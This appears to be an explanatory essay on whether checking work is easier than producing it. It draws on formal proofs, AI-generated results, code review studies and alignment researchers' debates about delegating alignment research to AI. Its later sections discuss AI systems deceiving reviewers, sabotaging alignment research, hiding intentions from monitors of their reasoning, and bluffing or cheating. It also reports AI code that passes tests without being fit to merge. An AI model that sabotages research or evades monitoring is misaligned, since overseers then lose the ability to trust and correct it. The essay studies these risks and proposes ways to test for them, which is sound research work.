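Lean comes closer than any other method here to confirming that no flaw exists. It rejects any proof that contains a bad step, however long or persuasive the proof is and whoever wrote it. A careful user also checks that the proof adds no extra assumptions and doesn't contain "sorry", the word that makes Lean accept a step without proof. A second, independent program can then recheck the result.

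But Lean confirms only the statement that somebody typed in. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a person still has to read this statement and decide whether it means the same as the original conjecture. If it doesn't, Lean won't detect the difference, and the result is a true theorem about something else.

Such a mistake can be small. Suppose someone wants to prove that two counts are equal, and writes in Lean that the first minus the second is 0. For natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean stops subtraction at 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. A proof of that statement would show only that the first count is no larger than the second.

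Reading a statement usually takes much less time than reading its proof, but it can require an expert, and OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the 6 October release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. They found that 42 per cent of the results had a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Each result took the model about three hours of computing, which they very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

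A formal proof may also cover less than its announcement. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture with a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted the proof for one such space. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the six accompanying papers argue that there are infinitely many. Similarly, The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the published result was narrower than the company's first announcement, and that OpenAI would not claim the $1 million prize for the problem.

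### Arguments that people have to read

Anthropic's model also found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic. The full cipher scrambles a message in at least ten rounds, and the attack works on seven. The attack needs about 2^89 operations and 2^105 messages encrypted under the victim's key, so nobody can run it, and the only way to check it is to follow the argument.

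| | HAWK | Seven-round AES |
|---|---|---|
| Time the model took to find the attack | About 60 hours, including its own checks | About a week |
| How people could check it | Run the code | Read the analysis |
| Time people needed | Hours | Two researchers needed nearly a month |

The researchers weren't experts in cryptography, and Anthropic's staff spent several hundred hours learning enough to validate the attack and write the paper. Experts might have been faster. Even so, the claim that checking is easier than producing leaves unclear who does each task. Checking the attack may well have been easier for these two people than inventing it would have been, but a machine invented it. When a machine does the producing, human checking can become the slowest step even if it is the easier task.

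*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's commentary on both attacks, calls checking the bottleneck. It says that models are better at producing misleading results that look real than at producing real ones. Many of the most impressive recent results avoided this problem because they came with either a Lean proof or a counterexample that anyone could compute.

Mathematicians had trouble with persuasive errors long before AI. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a flawed proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years.

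Kempe knew that every such map has a region with at most five neighbours. He proposed removing that region, colouring the rest of the map, and then putting the region back. If its neighbours used only three colours, the region could take the fourth. If they used all four, he freed a colour by swapping two colours, such as red and green, along a chain of connected regions. This works when the region has four neighbours. With five, Kempe sometimes needed two swaps, and he assumed he could make both. Each swap works alone, but the first can change the chains so that the second no longer works.

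In 1890 Percy Heawood drew a map on which the two colour swaps in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem give neighbouring regions the same colour. Anyone with the map and some coloured pencils can confirm the failure in minutes, although mathematicians took eleven years to find it. The map does not refute the theorem, because it can still be coloured with four colours in another way. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 by having a computer check a long list of cases, and Georges Gonthier completed a fully machine-checked proof in 2005.

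### Code that passes its tests

Software should be easy to check because programmers can run it. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct one. Passing a set of tests shows that the program works on the inputs tested.

*Research Update* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how much software tests miss. The researchers gave 18 real tasks from two open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ran the developers' own tests on its code, without showing the model the tests. The code passed on 38 per cent of attempts. The researchers then read 15 of the submissions, including four that had passed, and found none fit to merge into the projects.

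All four submissions that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do its main job correctly. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each one. Developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to do the original tasks, so the model's work would still have saved time.

A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used reviewers who decide what to merge. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, along with 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers didn't know which changes were written by AI.

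The maintainers accepted 68 per cent of the human changes that their projects had already merged. METR therefore treated 68 per cent as a perfect score, so a model would score 50 out of 100 if the maintainers accepted 34 per cent of its changes. Even after this correction, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests were not fit to merge. METR also estimated how long a task would take a human if Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50 per cent chance of completing it. The estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about eight minutes when it meant being accepted by maintainers.

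The reviews were not entirely realistic. Each model had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually get comments and try again. The maintainers also lacked their usual automatic tools, which may explain some of their disagreement with the earlier decisions.

The tests rarely rejected good solutions. The maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a good solution to only one. Failing the tests was therefore much stronger evidence of a flaw than passing was of a correct solution. Buzzard described an arithmetic check that works the same way. If somebody tells him that 131 × 137 is four million, he can reject the answer without a calculator, because the product of two odd numbers can't be even. But the check would not catch a wrong answer that was odd.

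Later models still often failed to meet maintainers' standards. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes a benchmark for which more than 20 maintainers helped set the standard for merging code. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, met it on 13.4 per cent of the tasks selected as the hardest. Stronger models have appeared since.

A program that passed a check against a complete specification would be correct, but somebody has to write that specification. One of METR's tasks asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji, which can be several characters joined together. The request was a few lines long, but the developers' tests contained 26 cases, including empty text, a starting point beyond the end, and positions that count backwards from the end. The person writing the specification has to decide what should happen in each case, just as the programmer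 does, so a specification can take as much work as the program. A specification for this function would still not cover whether the code was clear or well documented.

The work of writing a specification is easier to justify when many programs have to meet it. Suppose the specification and the program each take ten hours to write. The specification saves no time for one program, but it can then check a thousand attempts with almost no extra work. This suits the training of AI systems, which make many attempts at each task. Those attempts also give the systems many chances to find something the specification left out.

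### Papers judged by committee

Reviewers of research papers usually have neither a complete specification nor the time to repeat the work. The NeurIPS conference tested its reviewers' consistency in 2014 and 2021 by sending the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers (26 per cent) in 2014 and about 23 per cent in 2021. Leike's figure of 77 per cent agreement comes from the 2021 experiment.

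That figure includes many papers that both committees rejected. Suppose 1,000 papers go to two committees that each accept 250, and they disagree about 230. Then each committee accepts 115 papers that the other rejects, so the second committee rejects 46 per cent of the papers that the first accepts. The organisers of the 2021 experiment similarly concluded that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review again.

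Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later compared the papers' review scores with their citations. Higher scores went with more citations among the rejected papers but not among the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, since a paper can be widely cited and wrong.

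Reviewers also miss serious errors, and correcting them can be difficult. In *Updates!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a *Frontiers of Computer Science* paper that claimed to settle P versus NP. The paper assumed that any method for solving a certain kind of puzzle must divide it into smaller puzzles. Nobody has proved this, and Ryan Williams had published a method that contradicted the paper's main theorem. Williams and Eric Allender explained the error to the journal, but the editor-in-chief declined to retract the paper.

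Other experts easily recognised the flaw. The editor had the power to act on a correct report but refused, and it is unclear whether this was because they didn't understand the objection or for some other reason. A supervisor who relies on AI critics needs someone who will both understand their reports and act on them.

### An air conditioner with one hose

In 2022 John Wentworth argued against the idea that checking is easy, partly by using the example of a single-hose portable air conditioner he had bought. The machine cools some of the air in a room and uses the rest to carry heat out of the window, so warm air leaks in from outside to replace it. A second hose would let the machine use outdoor air instead. Wentworth argued that buyers enjoy the cold air coming out of the machine and don't notice the warm air leaking in, so manufacturers have little reason to fix the problem.

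Paul Christiano thought the loss was only 25 to 30 per cent, citing official efficiency ratings and a test by the review site Wirecutter. Neither measured the leak well. Wentworth's *Preregistration* recounts that Wirecutter had taken temperatures only within six feet of the machine. The official rating gave 80 per cent of its weight to conditions with outdoor air only 3°F warmer than indoor air, when leaking air does little harm.

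Wentworth built a second hose for an air conditioner out of cardboard. Before the test, he announced that he expected the difference between outdoor and indoor temperature to be at least 50 per cent larger with two hoses, and probably twice as large. Christiano's estimate implied a gain of 33 to 43 per cent. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* gives the measurements.

| Measure | One hose | Two hoses | Gain |
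|---|---|---|---|
| Room cooler than outdoors, low fan | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| Room cooler than outdoors, high fan | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |
| Room cooler than with the machine off, high fan | 2.6°F | 5.1°F | 96% |

By the agreed measure (first two rows), both men were wrong. But the room was 13.1°F cooler than outdoors even with the machine off, perhaps because the neighbouring rooms were cool. Wentworth therefore measured cooling from the room's temperature with the machine off (last row) and found that the second hose roughly doubled it. He warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he had chosen it after seeing the data.

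The outdoor temperature fell during the test with the machine off, so another reasonable correction gives a different answer. Subtracting 13.1°F from each figure in the first two rows leaves a gain of 28 per cent on the low fan and about 60 per cent on the high fan. Depending on the correction, the same measurements can support any answer from a small improvement to a doubling.

Christiano's calculation had problems too. He had estimated the share of the cooling that a single hose loses as

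(outdoor temperature − indoor temperature) / (exhaust temperature − indoor temperature).

For a room cooled from 85 to 70°F with exhaust air at 130°F, the calculated loss is 15/60, or 25 per cent. The real exhaust was only about 100°F, which doubles the loss to 50 per cent. But another commenter pointed out that some of the air the machine blows out would have leaked out of the house anyway, which roughly halves the loss. Allowing for humid air coming in then raised the estimate to between 35 and 40 per cent.

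Christiano hadn't thought of the point about leaking air, but he accepted it once somebody explained it. He thought he would have found it himself within a few hours, and connected this with his view that checking is easier than producing. The episode supports his view that people can recognise a flaw once someone points it out, but also Wentworth's view that flaws are hard to notice in the first place. Official raters and professional reviewers both used tests that largely missed this one.

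Even an exact measurement wouldn't have settled whether the single-hose air conditioner was a bad purchase. Wentworth thought a second hose, at $20, was obviously worth adding to a machine that cost $300 to $500. One engineer replied that the single-hose machine had cooled the room to about 66°F on a hot day, so it did what buyers wanted. Another commenter found that only three of 694 models on a large Dutch shopping site had two hoses. He took this as evidence that the market was meeting the needs of people who use an air conditioner for a few days a year. But two-hose models would be just as rare if buyers didn't know the benefits of a second hose.

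### Which cases get into the record

These examples are unrepresentative of the work that people might want to check. Wentworth admitted that he picked the air conditioner because it suited his argument, so he would have learned more from being wrong about it than from being right. AI's successes in mathematics and cryptography are just as unrepresentative, but they favour the view that checking is easier than producing.

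One reason is the way developers train AI. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argued in 2025 that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He called this the verifier's law. Training works best, in his account, when five conditions hold:

- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking one takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
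- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution;
- the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

Wei's example of a problem whose answers are easier to check than to find is packing 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger one. Google's AlphaEvolve has improved on known solutions to problems of this kind. At the other extreme, anyone can invent a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

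If Wei is right, the list of things AI has done will make checking look easier than it is. Suppose people want AI to do 1,000 tasks, of which 200 are easy to check. If AI systems learn to do 90 per cent of the easily checked tasks and 10 per cent of the rest, they will succeed at 180 easily checked tasks and 80 others. About 69 per cent of their successes will then be easy to check, compared with 20 per cent of all the tasks.

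Announcements also skew the record, because a company will naturally prefer to publish results that outsiders can confirm. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372. Anthropic is more confident about attacks it can run than about those it has to follow on paper. Records of failures also leave out mistakes that nobody has noticed. Kempe's proof of the four color theorem would have counted as a successful check until Heawood found the flaw in it.

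Choices about what to delegate have a similar effect. A company that can't judge a contractor's work has a reason to keep the job in-house or drop it, so its experience of delegation comes mostly from work it could judge. This weakens Leike's argument from jobs and consumer products, because markets for things buyers can't evaluate may stay small or never form.

People sometimes accept work before they can check it, though. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 changes that AI agents had written and established software projects had merged in May and June 2026. For 44.3 per cent of them, GitHub, the site that hosted the projects, showed no human reviewer. Some developers may have read the code without recording a review, but others probably relied on tests or on being able to undo the change. When checking takes more effort than it seems worth, people may accept the work unchecked, and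 a lack of complaints is then little evidence of its quality.

A score can meet most of Wei's conditions and still be easy to exploit. Average speed, the score that led to the parked car, was quick to compute for many plans at once, and it ranked every plan. But it didn't closely track what the city wanted, and that was the hardest condition to test in advance.

A fairer test of everyday checking would start with randomly chosen products. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth predicts that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it in depth, he would usually find hidden faults that he would gladly have paid to fix. One commenter has had the opposite experience, mostly discovering clever features in popular products that no buyer would have time to appreciate. Wentworth thinks the question is very testable, but that testing it would take a lot of work. Somebody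 would have to investigate many products in detail, and the air conditioner alone took more than a month.

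## Where alignment researchers disagree

Researchers who know these arguments well still disagree about whether checking is easier than producing. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth wrote that most of his disagreements with Paul Christiano arise because Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy and Wentworth doesn't. He put the chance that Christiano is right about this at approximately zero.

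An outsider can learn little from a researcher's confidence when equally experienced people reject the conclusion. The reasons each side gives are more useful, because we can ask what evidence would support or undermine each one. One commenter found it funny that so many smart people disagree about whether questions usually have easily checked answers. Another took the disagreement as strong evidence that questions don't usually have such answers.

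Wentworth expects AI systems' alignment research to have hidden faults, like the products in his house. He thinks software has them too, and that it has more room for improvement because users can't easily tell when it is bad. So once AI systems are better than people at writing numerical algorithms, he expects them to make AI a hundred or more times as efficient within a short time. He still sees a significant chance that people could successfully hand most alignment work to AI, though he wouldn't usually expect it to work.

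### "Easier" is not "easy"

Several researchers said that Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano. Christiano did not reply, and a commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* said he had withdrawn from public discussion of AI safety after starting work for the US government. Mark Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, wrote that Christiano doesn't think checking is generally easy. As an example, Xu said Christiano hires well because he knows how hard it is to tell whether someone is good at their job. Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* supports Xu's account. It discusses training models on people's judgements of what the models' actions will lead to, and the first reason it gives that simple versions might fail is that evaluating consequences is hard.

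Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that Wentworth had treated the claim that checking is easier than producing as a claim that checking is easy. Shah argued that faults he had missed in his refrigerator don't matter much to the question unless building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Another commenter gave the example of a pepper grinder, saying they could tell that it grinds pepper but had no idea how to make one.

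Shah conceded that his and Christiano's intuitions might, without their realizing it, come from thinking that checking is easy. But he argued that his views on AI don't depend on checking being easy. Suppose AI systems are twice as capable as people, who must now align systems four times as capable. People would lose little by delegating the research to the existing systems. If those systems are aligned, their help improves the odds, and if they aren't, research by people alone was unlikely to change much anyway.

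As Shah says, this argument takes the pace of AI progress as given. A government that could delay the next system would have a third option, and would need to know how reliable the checking is. Bad help can also be worse than none if it convinces people they have solved the problem.

Whether checking is easier than producing matters when a supervisor is choosing between delegating a task and doing it alone. Suppose one in ten of a city's own traffic plans fails, compared with one in twenty of the AI plans that pass the city's checks. The city should use the AI plans. But if a failed plan would destroy the city, both rates are far too high, and the difference between them matters little.

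Wentworth's proposed study of random household objects would measure how easy checking is in absolute terms, by counting the faults that buyers miss. To measure how easy checking is relative to producing, researchers would also have to compare the work of finding each fault with that of making a better product. One commenter suggested counting only faults that the makers probably knew about. That count would be closer to a supervisor's problem, which is to uncover information the AI system already has.

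### Judging alignment research

The researchers care about household goods mainly for what they suggest about delegating alignment research to AI. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks people should first aim to build AI systems that could safely do this research at least as well as top human experts, rather than work out alone how to align a superintelligence, since anyone who could align a superintelligence could also build such a system and would then have much faster help.

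Carlsmith thinks some of this research is much easier to judge than the rest:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a score | See whether the score rises | Improving a benchmark result |
| Ordinary science | Run experiments and test predictions | Testing whether a monitor detects deception |
| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Deciding whether a safety plan covers the right dangers |

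Joe Carlsmith is optimistic about automating empirical alignment research, since people have a good record of judging ordinary science. He worries more about conceptual research, because people have to check it by thinking and arguing, which are comparatively weak methods. In a talk at Anthropic, he gave philosophy, futurism and political debate as examples of fields where people have made less progress by thinking and arguing.

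Christiano had said that philosophy papers, futurism exercises and alignment ideas are easier to evaluate than to produce. Both men could be right, since a reader might need only a day to judge a philosophy paper that took a year to write, but still do barely better than guessing.

People can also judge work by how it came about. Someone reading a string theory textbook can study the physics or rely on the reputations of the professors who wrote it, and most readers do some of each. In his talk, Carlsmith compared this to a detective who hears a detailed, consistent alibi. The detective believes it partly because an ordinary suspect would struggle to invent one. A superintelligence could easily invent one, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence coming from it.

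Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first, then using it to improve how conceptual research is judged. For example, AI systems could put deliberate mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure how many a judge catches with different kinds of help. They could also predict the future of a simulated society, then run the simulation to check the prediction.

He doubts that help can make up for every lack of expertise. Average online crowd workers might never be able to judge new research in string theory, however many debates they heard. His own goal is less demanding because experts would judge systems about as good at research as they are. His plan would look more promising if the methods that caught planted mistakes also caught mistakes that experts had missed in real conceptual work.

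### Could a human convince anyone?

Jan Leike pointed out that people who reject delegation have to explain how human researchers could convince one another. These critics usually answer that human proposals are unlikely to have been selected for looking safe while being unsafe.

Wentworth adds that human researchers can observe their own thinking and explain it to others. He thinks faking a whole train of thought is harder for a person than faking a conclusion. But an AI system might think so differently from us that inventing an explanation we could follow would be easier for it than reasoning that way.

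Another participant in the 2022 discussion thought the danger was that bad proposals would convince people too easily, as had happened in philosophy and cryptography. The reply was that recognising good ciphers is still easier than designing them, even though people make mistakes. The participant answered that designing the cipher AES may have taken only about a tenth of the effort people had spent learning what makes a cipher secure, and that people still can't prove AES is secure. On this view, designing a secure cipher would be trivial compared with learning to recognise one with certainty.

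This disagreement is partly about whether the work of checking includes learning how to check. Cryptographers can reuse what they learn on every cipher they examine, which spreads out the effort of learning it. Alignment is a young field, so its researchers may still have most of that learning to do.

In the same discussion, Leike separated a strong version of his claim from a weak one. In the strong version, people without AI help could avoid accepting any bad proposals, in which case ordinary training on human approval should be enough. He thought this was unlikely, though he wasn't certain it would fail for the first systems that do useful alignment research. In the weak version, people with AI help are better at judging proposals than at producing them, and he was more optimistic about that.

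In both versions, rejecting good proposals does little harm because the system can produce more. Suppose it writes 1,000 proposals, of which ten are good. A judge who accepts two good ones and no bad ones succeeds, and does much better than a judge who accepts all ten good ones along with ten bad ones, because half of the proposals the second judge accepts are bad.

Human debates about alignment provide some evidence. One commenter called them the closest thing we can observe to AI systems debating alignment, and Carlsmith notes that researchers still disagree about which existing work is good. The commenter expected Christiano to concede the problem but argue that superhuman debaters would reduce it. Researchers could test this by asking experts on both sides to predict the results of experiments that will soon settle disputed alignment claims, both before and after hearing AI debates. Agreement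 among the experts would not be enough to show that the debates helped, since they could persuade everyone of the same mistake.

### Will AI systems try to fool reviewers?

Wentworth argues that far more proposals look good than are good, so choosing proposals that look good mostly yields bad ones, even without malice. One critic replied that the outcome depends on how hard it is to fool reviewers compared with doing the work, and on how a system's training generalizes to new tasks.

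Carlsmith treats deliberate sabotage separately from mistakes. If AI systems only make mistakes, companies trying to automate other kinds of research will face many of the same problems and have good reason to solve them. But a system secretly seeking power could do honest work on making AI more capable and sabotage only the alignment research. It could also withhold ideas that people would have recognised as good.

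Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in November 2025 that alignment was still hard and unsolved, although he considered most current models pretty well aligned. He said people could still review what those models did, and the ones that misbehaved were easy to catch, partly because their bad intentions appeared in their written reasoning. He expected more capable models to hide such intentions better. He was most concerned about training on long tasks, such as running a business for profit, because it could reward models for gathering resources and influence. He thought each danger he described had a less than 50 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe.

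Shah thinks the first system that significantly speeds up alignment research would very likely be unable to scheme successfully if developers kept its written reasoning readable and faithful to its actual thinking, and monitored it. Hubinger is less confident, because a model could sabotage a study by reversing the sign of some results, which might take too little thought to leave any trace in its written reasoning. One commenter replied that a saboteur who couldn't write anything down could do far less damage.

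Researchers could measure this by telling models to secretly sabotage real research projects, then comparing what reviewers miss with and without access to the models' reasoning. If reviewers who could read the reasoning missed only minor damage, that would support Shah's view. But the models would be following an instruction, and a model that chose to sabotage research might do it differently.

### A single property that is hard to check

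Xu accused Wentworth of moving from the claim that some properties are hard to check to the claim that most important ones are. Wentworth replied that his argument needs only one hard-to-check property, as long as people can't survive without it. His candidates included whether a system is strategically deceptive, whether it will build another AI system, and whether it understands words like "human" and "dead" as we do.

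Wentworth also gave an everyday example. You can tell at once whether you can sit on a chair, but he has often ended up with a sore neck at his desk because he hadn't noticed that he was looking at the screen from an awkward angle. Suppliers will provide whatever buyers can easily check, so he thinks the properties buyers can't check become the bottleneck.

Suppose an AI system is safe only if it has five independent properties. Developers are 99 per cent sure of each of the first four and 50 per cent sure of the fifth, which they can't check. The system has about a 48 per cent chance of being safe, and making the first four certain would raise this only to 50 per cent. But if ordinary training produces the fifth property 95 per cent of the time, the chance is about 91 per cent, even though nobody can check it. So the case against delegation depends on how often the property is missing as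 well as on how hard it is to check.

Xu replied that deception takes many forms, some of which people can check for. Another participant guessed that Xu would give a better than 30 per cent chance that removing the detectable forms would be enough, and that Wentworth would give less than 5 per cent. Xu thought the chance was pretty low if developers were committed to building a powerful system, but added that they could also study how often their training produced deception, and then stop or change the training. The participant doubted that companies would stop. By this point they disagreed more about what companies would do after detecting deception than about detecting it.

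Xu also doubts that anyone can reliably predict which property will be the bottleneck. He would try many approaches and see what works. Researchers could test this by training models with several kinds of hidden aims, building detectors for some of them, and checking whether those detectors also catch the rest. If they do, people may not need to foresee every kind of deception.

Researchers can't agree how to judge some properties of AI systems, and Hubinger's discussion contains an extreme example. He said he would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after full reflection over what a typical person would want, though it would be a close call. A critic replied that the model was no more than a millionth of the way there. Their disagreement was partly about what "full reflection" means, since Hubinger expected Claude to defer to people on such questions. But the model had been public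 since early 2024, and using it had not resolved the disagreement.

### Can people rely on AI helpers?

Leike wants AI helpers to point out flaws for people to confirm, which works only if the helpers find and report the important ones.

One reader of Hubinger's essay argued that each aligned model could help people align the next, slightly more capable one. The reader cited an experiment in which non-experts, helped by AI systems with some expertise, supervised a stronger misaligned model. Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope, but said that Anthropic still relied extensively on direct human review to catch alignment problems.

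Another commenter doubted that the experiment would carry over to superhuman systems. The people and the models had different strengths, so together they could do better than either alone, but that advantage would shrink once AI systems were better at everything. The helpers might also have learned from answers written by human experts, and there are no human experts at a superhuman level.

Researchers could train a helper model using only labels that non-experts could have produced, then test whether it still helps non-experts supervise a stronger model. Success would be better evidence that people can extend their own judgement, but the helper might still be using expert knowledge from its earlier training text.

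In a post from *rohinmshah's Shortform*, a collection of his short posts, Shah compares using AI systems for alignment research to hiring people. A manager wants to hire people more competent than himself, but might hire someone whose work looks good only because the manager is bad at judging it. Shah considers this risk more severe with AI but thinks people can manage it in a similar way. In the same post, written after the release of Google's Gemini 3, he also rejects the idea that Google DeepMind's safety plan is to have AI systems do its "alignment homework".

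Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, extended the comparison. He imagined a charity that hires ten thousand copies of one person, each thinking 50 times as fast as everyone else, and puts some of them in charge of recruitment. If those copies turn out to be bad choices, they can recruit more people like themselves, change the charity's culture and eventually remove its founders. He thought AI systems already bluffed and cheated more than human employees do.

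rohinmshah replied that people also bluff, flatter their bosses and prepare for interviews, and that they are better at not getting caught. If AI systems had only these problems, he would be much more optimistic, because developers have far more ways to control AI systems than employers have to control staff. Kokotajlo answered that human organisations often do drift away from their founders' aims. Shah agreed, but didn't consider this kind of drift a massive risk.

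The comparison to a manager overseeing an expert seems most useful when someone independent can check the work. A manager who cannot judge a chemist's work can ask an independent chemist, but copies of one model may share the same mistakes or aims. Developers could plant flaws in a piece of work and test whether independently trained models miss the same ones less often than copies of one model do. If independently trained models missed nearly all the same flaws, asking a second model would add little.

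### Knowing what to ask for

Wentworth thinks delegation often fails because the person delegating doesn't understand what they want or know what to pay attention to. For example, he couldn't use his own long-term values to choose a refrigerator. A commenter described a customer who asks a programmer for an app but has only a vague idea of it. Even after much discussion, the customer may be sure that the proposed app is wrong but unable to say what would be right. A helpful programmer could point out choices the customer hadn't considered, but the customer would have to rely on the programmer to do so.

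Another participant found that the difficulty depended on how much of a project they had to judge. Reviewing a colleague's finished code for a feature was much faster than writing it. Judging whether the feature was the right one to build required knowing the plan for the whole project. Watching people use it for a few months would usually show whether it had been worth building, but not whether the company was heading in the right direction. This participant wouldn't give any AI system full control of the future, because they didn't trust themselves to tell a good future from a bad one.

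One commenter replied that people find it much easier to say whether a situation is good than to bring it about. The commenter also thought that human values are simpler than many alignment researchers believe, and that AI systems could learn most of them from data. Another participant was not persuaded, and pointed out that people are often confused about whether changing jobs or moving to another country was a good decision.

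Xu would postpone many of these judgements. He wants to leave philosophically confusing questions for a long period of reflection and use AI systems in the meantime to keep as many options open as possible. The judge would then have to decide whether a plan closes off important options, but not which future is best. That question is narrower, but it can still be hard because people may not know which options they will later care about.

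To learn how often people change their minds about outcomes they have approved, researchers could ask residents to rate a new traffic plan after seeing a simulation, after using the roads for a month, and after several years. If most early ratings held up, people could rely more on their first judgement of similar plans. If many reversed, better explanations at the start might not be enough, because people would need to live with a plan to know what they think of it.

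### Time to correct mistakes

Christiano expects less capable systems to show many of the problems before any system can overpower humanity. He thinks researchers can almost certainly study how systems exploit their rewards in the laboratory in advance. If systems do start to deceive people about their aims, he thinks there is a better than 50 per cent chance that researchers can study that in advance too.

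Hubinger sees another way to run out of chances. A misaligned model too weak to take over could still sabotage alignment research and make its successor share its aims. The successor could do the same, so the original failure might stay hidden until much more powerful systems existed.

He also worries that the gap in ability between successive models keeps growing. Suppose successive models can complete tasks that take a person one, two, four and eight hours. The gaps grow if measured in hours (one, two, then four) but stay the same if measured in doublings. A commenter who had worked on a combined index of benchmark scores said progress on it looked steady rather than accelerating.

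Neither unit shows directly whether oversight is getting harder. A better test would be to have each model look for sabotage planted by its successor, with the same time and tools each generation. A steady detection rate would support the plan of using each model to check the next. If the rate fell from 90 to 80 and then to 60 per cent, developers would have a warning before it reached zero.

Gradual progress also helps only if people discover mistakes quickly enough. One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* listed ideas that looked good until people had built and sold them, including zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil. Some took decades to fail. If a new AI model arrives every six months and a flaw in alignment research takes two years to discover, developers will have built four more models by then.

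Shah described his plan, if it counts as one, as forecasting the capabilities and risks of the next systems, working out how to address them, and repeating. When a critic wanted a more detailed route to superintelligence, Shah answered that large, complex projects don't usually work that way, and compared alignment to a startup doing something new. He accepted that the methods must at some point transfer from systems that can't take over to systems that can. But he thinks this step is much smaller than the step from Gemini 3 to superintelligence, and that people can solve many problems before reaching it.

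80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, interviewed Shah in 2026. The host said Shah expected that the ordinary alignment techniques companies already use would probably prevent catastrophic misalignment. Shah said he had several separate reasons for optimism.
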